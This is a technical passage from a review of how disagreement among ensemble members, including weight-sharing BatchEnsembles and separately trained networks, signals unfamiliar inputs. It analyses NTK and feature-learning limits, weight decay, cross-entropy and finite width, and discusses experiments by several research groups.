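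s² + k²s² − 2k · ks² = s²(1 − k²)

As an example, one test input resembles the training input (k = 0.9) and another does not (k = 0.1). If each member's initial output has variance 1, s² is 2 for independent members and 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 for members with a correlation of 0.9.

| Members before training | s² | Final variance, k = 0.9 | Final variance, k = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 0.38 | 1.98 | 5.2 |
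| Correlated at 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.198 | 5.2 |

The correlation makes the disagreement ten times smaller but leaves the ratio unchanged. For Gaussian outputs, the sample variance of M members follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. If the scores at the two test inputs are independent, the unfamiliar input gets the higher score with probability 0.74 for two members and 0.90 for four. These probabilities are the AUROCs, and they are the same for both rows of the table.

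With a fixed threshold, how often a system abstains does depend on the scale of the disagreement. Suppose a system with two members abstains when the squared difference between their outputs exceeds 1. It abstains on the unfamiliar input 48% of the time if the members are independent, but only 2.5% of the time if they are correlated.

Noise unrelated to familiarity, such as rounding error, also lowers the AUROC more when disagreement is small. If it adds 0.1 to the variance of every difference, the AUROC of a four-member ensemble falls from 0.90 to 0.87 for independent members and to 0.73 for correlated ones.

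Adding estimated outcome noise to V can even reverse the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the members estimate a noise of 0.3 at the familiar input and 0.1 at the unfamiliar one. For two members, the expected V is a quarter of the variance in the table. Adding V to the noise gives the independent pair a total uncertainty of 0.395 at the familiar input and 0.595 at the unfamiliar one. The correlated pair's totals are 0.310 and 0.150, so the system would treat its prediction at the unfamiliar input as more reliable.

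### The shape of D also changes

The example kept k fixed, but k can differ between the regimes. The shared part of D is proportional to the inner product of gradient differences, (∇f_α(x) − ∇f_β(x)) · (∇f_α(x′) − ∇f_β(x′)). Any component common to the members' gradients cancels, and the remainder does not necessarily vary across inputs in the same way as the full kernel.

The recursions for ReLU networks show how large this effect is. The table gives the final variance of the difference for a network with two hidden layers, output scalings that stay at their initial values, and one training input. The test input has the same length as the training input, and the two cases are random signs (independent) and N(1, 0.5²) (collective). Variances are in units of the initial variance of the difference in the independent regime.

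| Cosine between test and training input | Independent | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The order is the same in both columns. From the top row to the bottom, disagreement grows by a factor of 4.7 in the independent regime and 3.8 in the collective one. The collective regime therefore reduces the contrast between rows here, but it reduces the size of the disagreement much more. The change in contrast could be larger, or in the opposite direction, for other architectures and datasets.

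### Stopping before the differences have settled

The formula for d∞ assumes that training continues until the members agree on the training inputs. In the collective regime, reaching agreement can take much longer than fitting the data, because the ensemble mean trains with the kernel A + (M − 1)B, while the differences between members train only with A − B.

If we ignore the members' own scalings, the relative cross-member kernel of 0.28 found for four hidden layers and N(1, 0.5²) gives an ensemble of four relative rates of 1.84 for the mean and 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 for the differences between members. When the mean has lost 99% of its error on a training input, 16% of the difference between two members remains on that input, compared with 80% in an ensemble of fifty.

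If a share q of the difference remains at the training input, the final variance in the one-input example becomes s²[1 − k²(1 − q²)]. The variance at the unfamiliar input is then 4.7 times that at the familiar input for q = 0.16 and only 1.4 times for q = 0.80, compared with 5.2 times at the end of training. Stopping early therefore leaves more disagreement, but much of the extra disagreement is on familiar inputs, where it is unhelpful.

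The choice of γ(M) matters when the number of training steps is fixed. With γ(M) = 1, the shared part of D has a factor of 1/M, so the shared weights remove differences M times more slowly than with γ(M) = M. This does not slow the members' own scalings. In a large collective ensemble with γ(M) = 1, the mean still trains at a reasonable rate but the differences hardly change, and a learning curve for the mean would not show this.

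Common stopping rules do not monitor the differences either. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compare stopping each member when its own validation performance stalls with stopping all members when the performance of their averaged prediction stalls. They suggest the second rule might allow longer training.

### Weight decay

Weight decay penalizes the squared size of the weights, which pulls them towards zero. This can remove differences between ensemble members that fitting the training data alone would not remove.

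The effect is easiest to see when the members use the same fixed features and train only a linear layer on top. The squared loss is then convex, and with the penalty it has a single minimum. Every member reaches this minimum from any starting point, so no disagreement remains there. If the penalty shrinks the weights at rate λ, the difference between two members after time t is e^(−λt) times what it would have been without the penalty. This factor is the same for every input, so the ranking of inputs by disagreement stays the same until the differences are too small to measure.

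This kind of convexity explains why the members became almost identical when Velikanov and colleagues trained scalings only in the last hidden layer. All the members then use the same features, and their outputs are linear in the scalings, so they descend the same convex loss surface to the same minimum.

The loss of a full network is not convex, and weight decay also breaks the assumption of a constant kernel. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (2020) finds that, with weight decay, the kernel of an infinitely wide network decays exponentially and the network's output falls to zero after a time of order 1/λ. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) also finds that the kernel and prediction end at zero, for networks such as ReLU networks in the parametrization used here. Every member of an ensemble of such networks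 would then predict zero, so there would be no disagreement. In the experiments with finite networks, however, the output did not decay to zero, so this end point is of little use for predicting the outcome of an ordinary training run.

Small experiments by Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, give more direct evidence about ensembles. Without a penalty their networks overfitted, and with ordinary weight decay the ensemble lost diversity. Pearce and colleagues proposed pulling each network's weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) also argues that weight decay penalises diversity, and adds that choosing hyperparameters by validation performance favours a narrow range of weights.

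The limit shows what anchoring changes. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) derives the final output of a wide network under such a penalty, and the initial function is still part of the answer. The same steps applied to the difference between two members give

d∞(x) = d₀(x) − D(x, X) [D(X, X) + βI]⁻¹ d₀(X)

where β grows with the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. Differences now survive away from the data, and part of the initial difference also remains on the training inputs. Anchoring does not guarantee a better system, though. When Pearce and colleagues used disagreement to guide exploration in a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, the anchored ensemble did no better than an ordinary one.

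The convex argument applies less strongly to BatchEnsemble than to a set of linear layers, because Wen and colleagues did not penalise each member's scalings. Weight decay on the shared weights still changes the kernel, but it does not directly pull the scalings of different members together.

### Classifiers

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. With two classes and one output f per member, the gradient of this loss with respect to the output is p(f) − y. The label still cancels when we subtract one member's gradient from another's, but the result is p(f_α) − p(f_β). When the difference d between the two outputs is small, this is about p̄(1 − p̄)d, where p̄ is the probability at the mean output.

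The rate at which a difference shrinks therefore depends on the mean prediction, which depends on the labels. The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.25 at p̄ = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p̄ = 0.99, so the difference between members shrinks about 25 times more slowly once the ensemble fits an example that confidently. The members' outputs may never come close to agreeing on the training set, even though their probabilities do.

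Confidence also reduces the disagreement between members' predicted probabilities on a test input. Two members whose outputs differ by 1 give probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 if their mean output is zero, but 0.994 and 0.984 if it is 4.6. A confidently wrong mean can therefore hide a difference that is clear in the raw outputs. Velikanov and colleagues used cross-entropy and weight decay in their experiments, so the difference equation does not describe those runs exactly.

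### Finite width

In a finite network the kernels are random, so A differs slightly between members and B between pairs. The other members' errors then no longer cancel exactly. If all members have the same error e(x_b) on each training example, their difference still changes at the rate

−(1/n) Σ_b Σ_γ [Θ_αγ(x, x_b) − Θ_βγ(x, x_b)] e(x_b)

where γ runs over the members. The labels are part of e, so finite width makes disagreement depend on them again.

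*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) derives the corresponding terms for separate networks. The variance from the random initial outputs remains as the width grows, while the parts that involve the random kernel fall in proportion to 1/width. One of these kernel parts would be present even if every network started with an output of zero.

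The two sources of disagreement were also tested separately, using linearised convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the kernels were random, the variance had an AUROC of 0.57 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.69 on LSUN (photographs of scenes). When only the initial outputs were random, the values were 0.51 and 0.76. Neither source was better on both datasets, so the source of disagreement matters as well as the amount.

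Disagreement from random kernels may also reflect limited model capacity rather than a lack of data. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied models that combine fixed random features linearly and have more features than training points. They proved that the variance in predictions across such models equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of one of them and those of an infinitely wide model. This variance therefore measures how much a model's prediction would change if it had more capacity.

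If the features are Gaussian, this variance is also proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard measure of uncertainty due to limited data. The two can differ for more realistic features, and Dern and colleagues found substantial differences across the input range using 200 ReLU features and six training points. However, these models have no random initial function, so the result does not cover the part of the disagreement that remains in the infinite-width limit.

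### Small disagreement and uninformative disagreement

Disagreement can fail as a warning in two ways that need different remedies. In the first, disagreement is small everywhere but still larger on unfamiliar inputs, as in the example with correlated members. The designer can then set the threshold using held-out familiar inputs, use more precise arithmetic, and keep the disagreement score separate from the estimated outcome noise.

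Disagreement is uninformative if it is no larger on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Suppose that D is k = 0.9 between the training input and each of two other inputs, one familiar and one unfamiliar. Independent members then have a final variance of 0.38 at both, so the AUROC is 0.5. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, and neither can making the members more independent if k stays the same.

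Experiments on BatchEnsemble do not always separate these failures. Zamyatin and colleagues found that ensemble members were nearly identical on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so their disagreement was small. The out-of-distribution results were close to those of a single network, but they come from the averaged prediction, so they do not show how well the remaining disagreement would have ranked the inputs.

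*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports better results on tabular and time-series data, where the uncertainty ranked examples by how hard they were to predict. When the data shifted, the epistemic part of the uncertainty rose more for BatchEnsemble than for a deep ensemble on one dataset, Phoneme, but the deep ensemble had the largest rise on California housing data. Ranking examples by difficulty is a different test from detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the results suggest that uncertainty estimates can still be useful when ensemble members share weights.

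The regime determines how far apart the members start and whether their differences come from independent random functions or from variations on a common one. Whether the differences that remain after training are larger on unfamiliar inputs depends on the regime and also on the shape of D, the loss, the penalty and the length of training.

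## Separately trained networks: how informative full independence is

In the independent regime, disagreement in a very wide weight-sharing ensemble should be only about as useful as disagreement among separately trained networks. The NTK limit gives the exact variance of separately trained networks, but what this variance measures is less clear, and experimental results are mixed.

### The variance of a wide deep ensemble

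Let Q(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹, so that the formula for a trained network in the NTK limit becomes f∞(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)). Only the untrained function f₀ differs between networks. If K(x, x′) is the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at x and x′, the variance across trained networks is

V(x) = K(x, x) − 2 Q(x) K(X, x) + Q(x) K(X, X) Q(x)ᵀ

With a single training input x′, Q(x) is the number q = Θ(x, x′)/Θ(x′, x′), and the random part of the trained output is f₀(x) − q f₀(x′). Its variance is

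V(x) = K(x, x) − 2q K(x, x′) + q² K(x′, x′)

A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over functions and updates it on the data to get a posterior. If the prior is a Gaussian process with covariance K, the posterior variance has the same form but with q = K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′), the value that minimizes the variance. A deep ensemble computes q from Θ instead. In general Θ is not proportional to K, so the ensemble's variance is larger than the posterior variance.

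He and colleagues trace the mismatch to the layers before the last one. The NTK, Θ, sums contributions from all the weights, and the last layer's weights contribute exactly K. The earlier layers contribute the rest, Θ − K, which affects how the network learns but has no counterpart in the covariance of its initial outputs. Training only the last layer would remove the mismatch, but the earlier layers would not adapt to the data.

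He and colleagues instead add a fixed random function δ to each member:

1. Draw a second set of random weights and set those of the last layer to zero.
2. Let δ(x) be the inner product of these weights with the gradient of the member's output at its starting weights.
3. Train the member as usual on f + δ, without changing δ.

In the infinite-width limit, δ is independent of f₀ and has covariance Θ − K, so the starting function f₀ + δ has covariance Θ. This is the same kernel that governs training, so each trained member is a sample from a true posterior. The posterior variance is Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x). Adding δ does not change the average prediction of a large ensemble. He and colleagues proved that the posterior variance is never smaller than the variance of a deep ensemble, which is never smaller than the variance from training only the last layer.

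The table extends the earlier calculation for independent members to the other two methods, again with two hidden ReLU layers and one training input. Variances are in units of the untrained network's variance.

| Cosine between test and training input | Only the last layer trains | Deep ensemble | Deep ensemble with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 2.39 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 2.84 |

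Adding δ makes the variance several times larger but reduces the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. From the top row to the bottom, the variance grows by a factor of 4.7 for the deep ensemble but only 2.5 with δ. For two members with independent scores at the two inputs, the AUROC falls from 0.73 to 0.64. A valid posterior can therefore be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, at least when the ensemble is small.

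In He and colleagues' experiments, δ helped mainly when the data shifted. Ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST made about 0.2% more errors on ordinary digits with δ than without it. The researchers then mixed in images from NotMNIST and counted every prediction on those as an error. Among predictions above 60% confidence, the ensembles with δ had an error rate more than 15% lower than the deep ensembles. The two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference when they were trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar images were house numbers from SVHN. All these comparisons used the confidence of the averaged prediction, so they do not isolate disagreement.

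### Initial functions and initial kernels

Networks of finite width also differ in their kernels. Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, on points arranged in a star shape on a plane. The variance of their predictions followed an input's distance from the training points when only the initial functions differed, and the input's angle to those points when only the kernels differed. Disagreement from kernel differences alone might therefore fail to flag an input that lies far from the data but in the same direction.

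They also separated the two sources in ordinary, non-linear training. Subtracting each network's initial output from its predictions removes the differences between initial functions. To remove the differences between kernels, they started every member from the same weights and replaced the shared initial output with that of a different fixed random network for each member. The table gives the AUROC of the variance for networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 or MNIST training set. The OOD images were house numbers (SVHN), scenes (LSUN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten letters (E-MNIST).

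| What differs at the start | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | MNIST vs Fashion-MNIST | MNIST vs E-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions and kernels (deep ensemble) | 0.557 | 0.884 | 0.974 | 0.930 |
| Kernels only | 0.554 | 0.791 | 0.924 | 0.873 |
| Functions only | 0.455 | 0.864 | 0.988 | 0.943 |

The independent networks detected scenes well but were barely better than chance on house numbers. When the members differed only in their initial functions, the AUROC for house numbers was below 0.5, so they tended to disagree less on house numbers than on familiar images. This can also happen in the wide limit if an unfamiliar-looking input is close to the training data under the kernel.

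On MNIST, ensemble members that started from identical weights and differed only in a fixed added function detected unfamiliar images better than a deep ensemble did. This is encouraging for ensembles that use less compute, but the members still trained separately, so the result does not show that they could share weights during training.

The effect was much smaller in a larger network, a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.830 for the deep ensemble, 0.831 when only the kernels differed and 0.827 when only the initial functions differed. Kobayashi and colleagues report that removing the initial functions helped on most of the other datasets, but at a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.2. Their theory assumes squared loss and nearly linear training, and they do not claim it covers this network.

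### One larger network instead of an ensemble

Even when disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs, it may add nothing to the uncertainty that each network already expresses. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by measuring the uncertainty of a prediction as U(p) = 1 − Σ_c p_c². This is zero when all the probability is on one class. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

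U(p̄) = V + (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ)

V is the variance across members, summed over the classes, and the rest of the total uncertainty is the members' average uncertainty. If one member predicts 99/1 and another 1/99, the total is 0.50, of which 0.48 is disagreement and 0.02 is average uncertainty. Confident members can therefore disagree strongly, so the two parts need not rise together.

Abe and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared the usual test images with shifted ones: newly collected test sets, photographs of the same classes from another source, and artificially corrupted images. The members disagreed more on the shifted images, as expected. But among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, the variance of their predictions was nearly the same for usual and shifted images. The remaining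 differences were only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

A system that already uses the members' average uncertainty would therefore have gained little from also using their disagreement to detect these shifts. By contrast, Abe and colleagues showed an example in which exact Bayesian inference did give a higher variance on OOD inputs after the same kind of adjustment. All their shifted image sets contained the same classes as the training data, so the ensemble result may not carry over to inputs from new classes, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

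Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network, WideResNet-18-4. The two had almost the same Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities; lower is better), 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set, CIFAR-10.1. For each image, they measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1. For an ensemble of another architecture, VGG-11, the correlation with the wider network's improvements was 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on shifted images.

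These correlations were about as high as one would expect between two equally accurate ensembles. They matter for disagreement because V equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's. Averaging therefore helps most on the inputs where members disagree most, and a larger network tends to help on the same inputs.

For linear models on random features, Dern and colleagues derived the link between disagreement and capacity from a theorem that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model with infinitely many features. The variance around the average is therefore also the mean squared distance from the infinitely wide model.

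The theorem assumes that the models fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights, and that the feature values do not have very heavy tails. ReLU features meet one of its technical conditions only approximately. With a small penalty on the weights, the difference between the average and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to the penalty. Dern and colleagues also trained neural networks on 12,000 examples of California housing data, and found that ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had similar errors.

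Measuring the effect of capacity does not make disagreement useless as a sign of missing data. In the Gaussian case, with D features and N training points, the variance of one model's prediction is

V(x) = r²(x) · ‖h∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

where r²(x) is the Gaussian-process posterior variance and ‖h∞‖ measures the size of the infinitely wide solution. Only r²(x) depends on the test input, so disagreement ranks inputs exactly as the Bayesian variance would. For other features, V(x) can include a further factor that also changes with x and may alter the ranking. Dern and colleagues therefore advise caution in safety-critical uses, but they do not show that disagreement generally fails to detect unfamiliar inputs.

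Defenders of deep ensembles argue that the spread can be useful without being an exact posterior. He and colleagues cite Wilson and Izmailov, who see a deep ensemble as an approximation to Bayesian averaging. On this view, random starts and noisy training lead to different plausible solutions, while weight decay acts as a rough prior. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles reliably improve on a single member in both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, and that training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They object to treating disagreement as a special source of information about unfamiliar data.

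### Disagreement in wider networks

If an ensemble resembles a larger network, an ensemble of large networks may resemble an ensemble of ensembles. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from this comparison. Suppose we divide many trained networks into groups, average the predictions within each group and measure the disagreement between the group averages. Each average approaches the same value as the groups grow, so the disagreement between them goes to zero. The individual networks still disagree, but the averages hide it. In terms of mutual information,

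total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

Kirsch tested this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using SVHN as the unfamiliar data. He divided the networks into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups became larger, the disagreement between them shrank and its AUROC slowly fell. He suggests that wide networks contain many partly independent predictors and average them internally in the same way, so the wide networks in an ensemble disagree less with each other.

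He looked for this effect by training ensembles of ten networks on MNIST at several widths. The smallest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and the widest had 128 times as many. Accuracy stayed between 98% and 98.7%. The table gives the average mutual information on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, and the AUROC for telling the two datasets apart by mutual information or by the entropy of the averaged prediction.

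| Width | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Ratio | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×8 | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 8.9 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

As the networks got wider, disagreement fell by about half on unfamiliar images and by about three quarters on familiar ones. The ratio between them doubled, and detection improved slightly. A system with a fixed threshold would have accepted more unfamiliar images, while one that reset its threshold on familiar data would have done slightly better. Entropy was a better score than disagreement at every width. Kirsch also notes that an earlier study found the same improvement on MNIST but a marked deterioration on CIFAR-10.

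He then tried to recover the hidden disagreement from a single trained network, 64 times as wide as the smallest. He trained ten sets of masks, each of which kept only some rows and columns of the weight matrices, to give low error on the training data while differing from one another as much as possible. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width, but their averaged prediction was worse at detecting Fashion-MNIST than the original network's softmax entropy.

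Kirsch took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, removed the final step that averages over regions of the image, and treated the predictions from different regions as ensemble members. This improved the ranking of errors for some models and numbers of regions, but often worsened calibration. The experiments show that one network can produce varied predictions, but not that wide networks disagree less because of internal averaging. The MNIST masks were also trained to differ.

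In the NTK limit, V(x) stays positive away from the training data for standard networks because their initial functions differ. Kirsch, who links the loss of disagreement to NTK theory, writes instead that infinitely wide networks converge to identical functions from any random start. That would be true if every network started with an output of zero, and it is true in a different infinite-width limit, in which networks learn features.

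### The feature-learning limit

The two limits differ in how the last layer scales its output. If the last layer adds N independent random contributions, each with mean zero and variance one, the sum has variance N. The NTK parametrization divides the sum by √N, so the initial output has variance 1 at every width. The feature-learning parametrization divides it by N, so the variance is 1/N, or 0.0001 for 10,000 neurons. This parametrization also raises the learning rate in proportion to N so the output can still change at a normal speed.

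Under the mean-field or maximal update parametrization (μP), the hidden features change noticeably during training even in an infinitely wide network. The kernel changes too, but in the same way for every random initialization. In this limit, the initial function vanishes and the features follow a deterministic path, so independently trained members all learn the same function and do not disagree.

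Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated how networks of finite width depart from the infinite-width limit. To leading order, the variance of a prediction across random initializations falls as 1/N, where N is the width. They compared the theory with 1,000 networks of 256 neurons, each trained on a single example. The variance at the training input first rose, then fell to zero as the networks fitted the example. At another input it remained positive, but was lower when feature learning was stronger. Stronger feature learning also reduced the variance of the raw outputs in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with little effect on accuracy.

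Real networks can still be far from this limit. In a two-layer linear model, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the total variance on the training examples grows in proportion to the number of examples divided by the width. The leading-order theory breaks down when the number of examples is similar to the width, and large datasets contain far more examples than a layer has neurons. The derivation is also only as rigorous as is usual in physics, and is not a formal proof.

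Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, measured how wide a network has to be to behave almost like much wider ones. They used μP and mostly trained on data without repeating it. On CIFAR-5m, which has five million small images, a width of 128 was enough through a full pass over the data. The width required was about 512 on ImageNet, for four passes with heavy data augmentation, and about 4,000 on Wikitext-103, a language-modelling task. Sufficiently wide networks agreed on individual test inputs as well as on average error. Vyas and colleagues did not find this consistency with the NTK parametrization.

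*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) likewise finds that networks with stronger feature learning approach their infinite-width behaviour at smaller widths. Design choices that improve feature learning may therefore reduce the disagreement that an abstaining system relies on. Kirsch's MNIST networks do not test this prediction directly, because he trained every width with the same learning rate and does not report using μP scaling.

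Differences between networks persisted more on harder tasks and with repeated data. When Vyas and colleagues trained for several passes over 200,000 images, the variance on the training images did not reach zero even at the largest widths, although it came close on test images. With 50,000 images, half of them with noisy labels, the variance was much larger. In that case, disagreement partly reflects how the networks fitted the noise, whereas in the constant-kernel limit it does not depend on the labels.

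The same experiments show a limit to using disagreement as a measure of the effect of added capacity. When the data was not repeated, an ensemble of narrow networks did worse than a single wide one, even after averaging had removed the variation between random starts. The narrow networks shared an error that the wide network did not have. The expected squared difference between a narrow network's prediction and the wide one's is the variance among the narrow networks plus the square of this shared difference. The squared shared difference was much larger than the variance, so disagreement, which measures only the variance, would greatly understate how much a wider network would change the prediction.

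Velikanov and colleagues derived the independent regime with the NTK scaling, which preserves the random initial functions at any width. Under the feature-learning scaling, even if an ensemble perfectly matched separately trained networks, the disagreement among its members would vanish as the networks got wider. Neither Vyas and colleagues nor Bordelon and Pehlevan tested OOD detection, so we don't know whether the small disagreement left at practical widths would still be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.

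## BatchEnsemble with scalings centred on one

The infinite-width theory classifies a BatchEnsemble by the mean of its initial scalings, but knowing whether the classification matters in practice requires measurements on trained networks. Zamyatin and colleagues measured disagreement in a BatchEnsemble whose scalings were initialised from N(1, 0.5²), and found that its members behaved almost like one network.

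### Disagreement on photographs and digits

Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs. They compared a single network, four separate networks and a BatchEnsemble of four members, each with five random seeds. The table gives the members' Jensen–Shannon divergence on the CIFAR-10 test images, on badly corrupted versions of them (CIFAR-10C) and on images of house numbers (SVHN). The last two columns show how well the highest class probability in the averaged prediction separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN.

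| | Divergence, CIFAR-10 | Divergence, CIFAR-10C | Divergence, SVHN | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | – | – | 0.893 | 0.318 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.888 | 0.297 |
| BatchEnsemble, kernel-wise | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.911 | 0.231 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.277 | 0.924 | 0.199 |

The ordinary BatchEnsemble detected house numbers (SVHN) about as well as the single network, and the small differences are within the variation between seeds. Its accuracy was 93.8%, compared with 94.1% for the single network and 95.2% for the deep ensemble. On SVHN, disagreement made up 2% of the BatchEnsemble's total entropy and 33% of the deep ensemble's.

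In convolutional layers, an ordinary BatchEnsemble multiplies whole channels, whereas the kernel-wise variant multiplies the individual entries of each small filter. Its members disagreed about four times as much on SVHN, but the added disagreement accounted for only 0.033 of the 0.197 rise in total entropy. The rest came from members being individually less certain.

To exclude the effect of convolutional layers, Zamyatin and colleagues also trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 neurons. The BatchEnsemble's members almost never predicted different labels, even on pictures of clothing. The cosine similarity between their weights was close to 1, the value for weights that point in exactly the same direction.

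That similarity is higher than the starting scalings would produce. For scalings drawn from N(1, 0.5²), the expected cosine similarity between two members' weights in a wide layer is 1/(1.25 × 1.25) = 0.64. Training must therefore have made the members' weights more similar. In the constant-kernel limit the weights hardly change, so the similarity would have stayed near 0.64.

### The rank-1 constraint and the starting scalings

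Zamyatin and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble's design limits how much its members can differ. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, must give a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of a single row. Its rows could be (1, 2) and (2, 4), but not (1, 2) and (3, 4). Separate networks have no such restriction. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weights a BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those that separate networks can reach, just as a line has zero area in a plane.

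The proof is correct, but it concerns weights rather than predictions. It also applies to scalings that start as random signs, which make the members fully independent in the infinite-width limit. A small set of reachable weights can therefore still produce very different functions.

The kernel-wise variant also suggests that a shortage of parameters does not fully explain the low disagreement. A 3 × 3 filter has nine shared weights for each pair of input and output channels, and each member adds six numbers of its own. Four members then have 9 + 4 × 6 = 33 numbers per pair, compared with 36 in four separate networks. Some of the 33 are redundant, since doubling one factor and halving the other changes nothing. Even so, the variant had most of a deep ensemble's parameters but less than a sixth of its disagreement on SVHN. The extra freedom did raise disagreement to four to five times that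 of the ordinary BatchEnsemble.

The starting scalings are another possible explanation. Scalings drawn from N(1, 0.5²) and divided by √1.25 have a mean square of 1 and a mean of 0.89. This corresponds to p = 0.89 in the experiments by Velikanov and colleagues, well inside the range where members stayed close to one good model.

Training the same ResNet-18 from starting scalings with mean zero would help to separate the explanations. The members should still end up nearly identical if the rank-1 constraint is responsible, but disagreement should rise towards that of the deep ensemble if the starting scalings are. Zamyatin and colleagues did not run this comparison. They say that drawing the scalings from N(1, 0.5²) follows the original implementation, but the original BatchEnsemble paper recommends random signs.

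### The original BatchEnsemble results

Wen and colleagues reported much better results in 2020. On CIFAR-10, a single network was 95.31% accurate, a BatchEnsemble of four 95.94% and four separate networks 96.30%. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 78.32%, 80.32% and 81.02%. BatchEnsemble therefore delivered roughly two thirds to three quarters of the improvement from separate networks. The two studies differed in several ways:

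| | Wen and colleagues | Zamyatin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scalings | Random signs | N(1, 0.5²) |
| Network | ResNet-32 with four times the usual filters | ResNet-18 |
| BatchEnsemble training | 375 epochs | 75 epochs |
| Images per member | A quarter of each batch | The whole batch |
| BatchEnsemble's gain over a single network, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 points | −0.3 points |
| Deep ensemble's gain over a single network, CIFAR-10 | 0.99 points | 1.1 points |

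Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy largely to scale, saying that the earlier networks were wider, deeper and trained for longer. Width is the weakest part of this explanation. ResNet-32 normally has 16, 32 and 64 filters in its three stages, so the enlarged version has 64, 128 and 256. The standard ResNet-18 is at least as wide, with between 64 and 512.

The difference in training length is also smaller than it looks, because a member that sees a quarter of each batch makes about 94 passes over the images in 375 epochs, compared with 75 passes in the later study. But the shared weights received about five times as many updates. Wen and colleagues add that giving members different images at each step can itself make them more diverse.

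Zamyatin and colleagues also suspect that the earlier gains came mostly from larger capacity. But in Wen and colleagues' experiments, BatchEnsemble did better than a single network of the same enlarged design, so capacity alone cannot explain the difference. The single network was trained less, though, for 250 epochs.

A second set of runs varied the number of training images. The last column gives BatchEnsemble's improvement over a single network as a share of the deep ensemble's improvement.

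| Share of CIFAR-10 training images | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.22% | 95.61% | 96.09% | 45% |
| 50% | 92.20% | 92.93% | 93.01% | 90% |
| 20% | 82.32% | 86.08% | 86.17% | 98% |
| 10% | 69.37% | 76.75% | 76.77% | over 99% |

Disagreement followed the same pattern. When trained on all the images, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed less than separate networks did, which Wen and colleagues attributed to the limited expressiveness of rank-1 scalings. When trained on half the images or fewer, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed about as much as separate networks. The rank-1 constraint was the same in every run, so it does not by itself prevent disagreement. It may matter more when the members have more data to fit.

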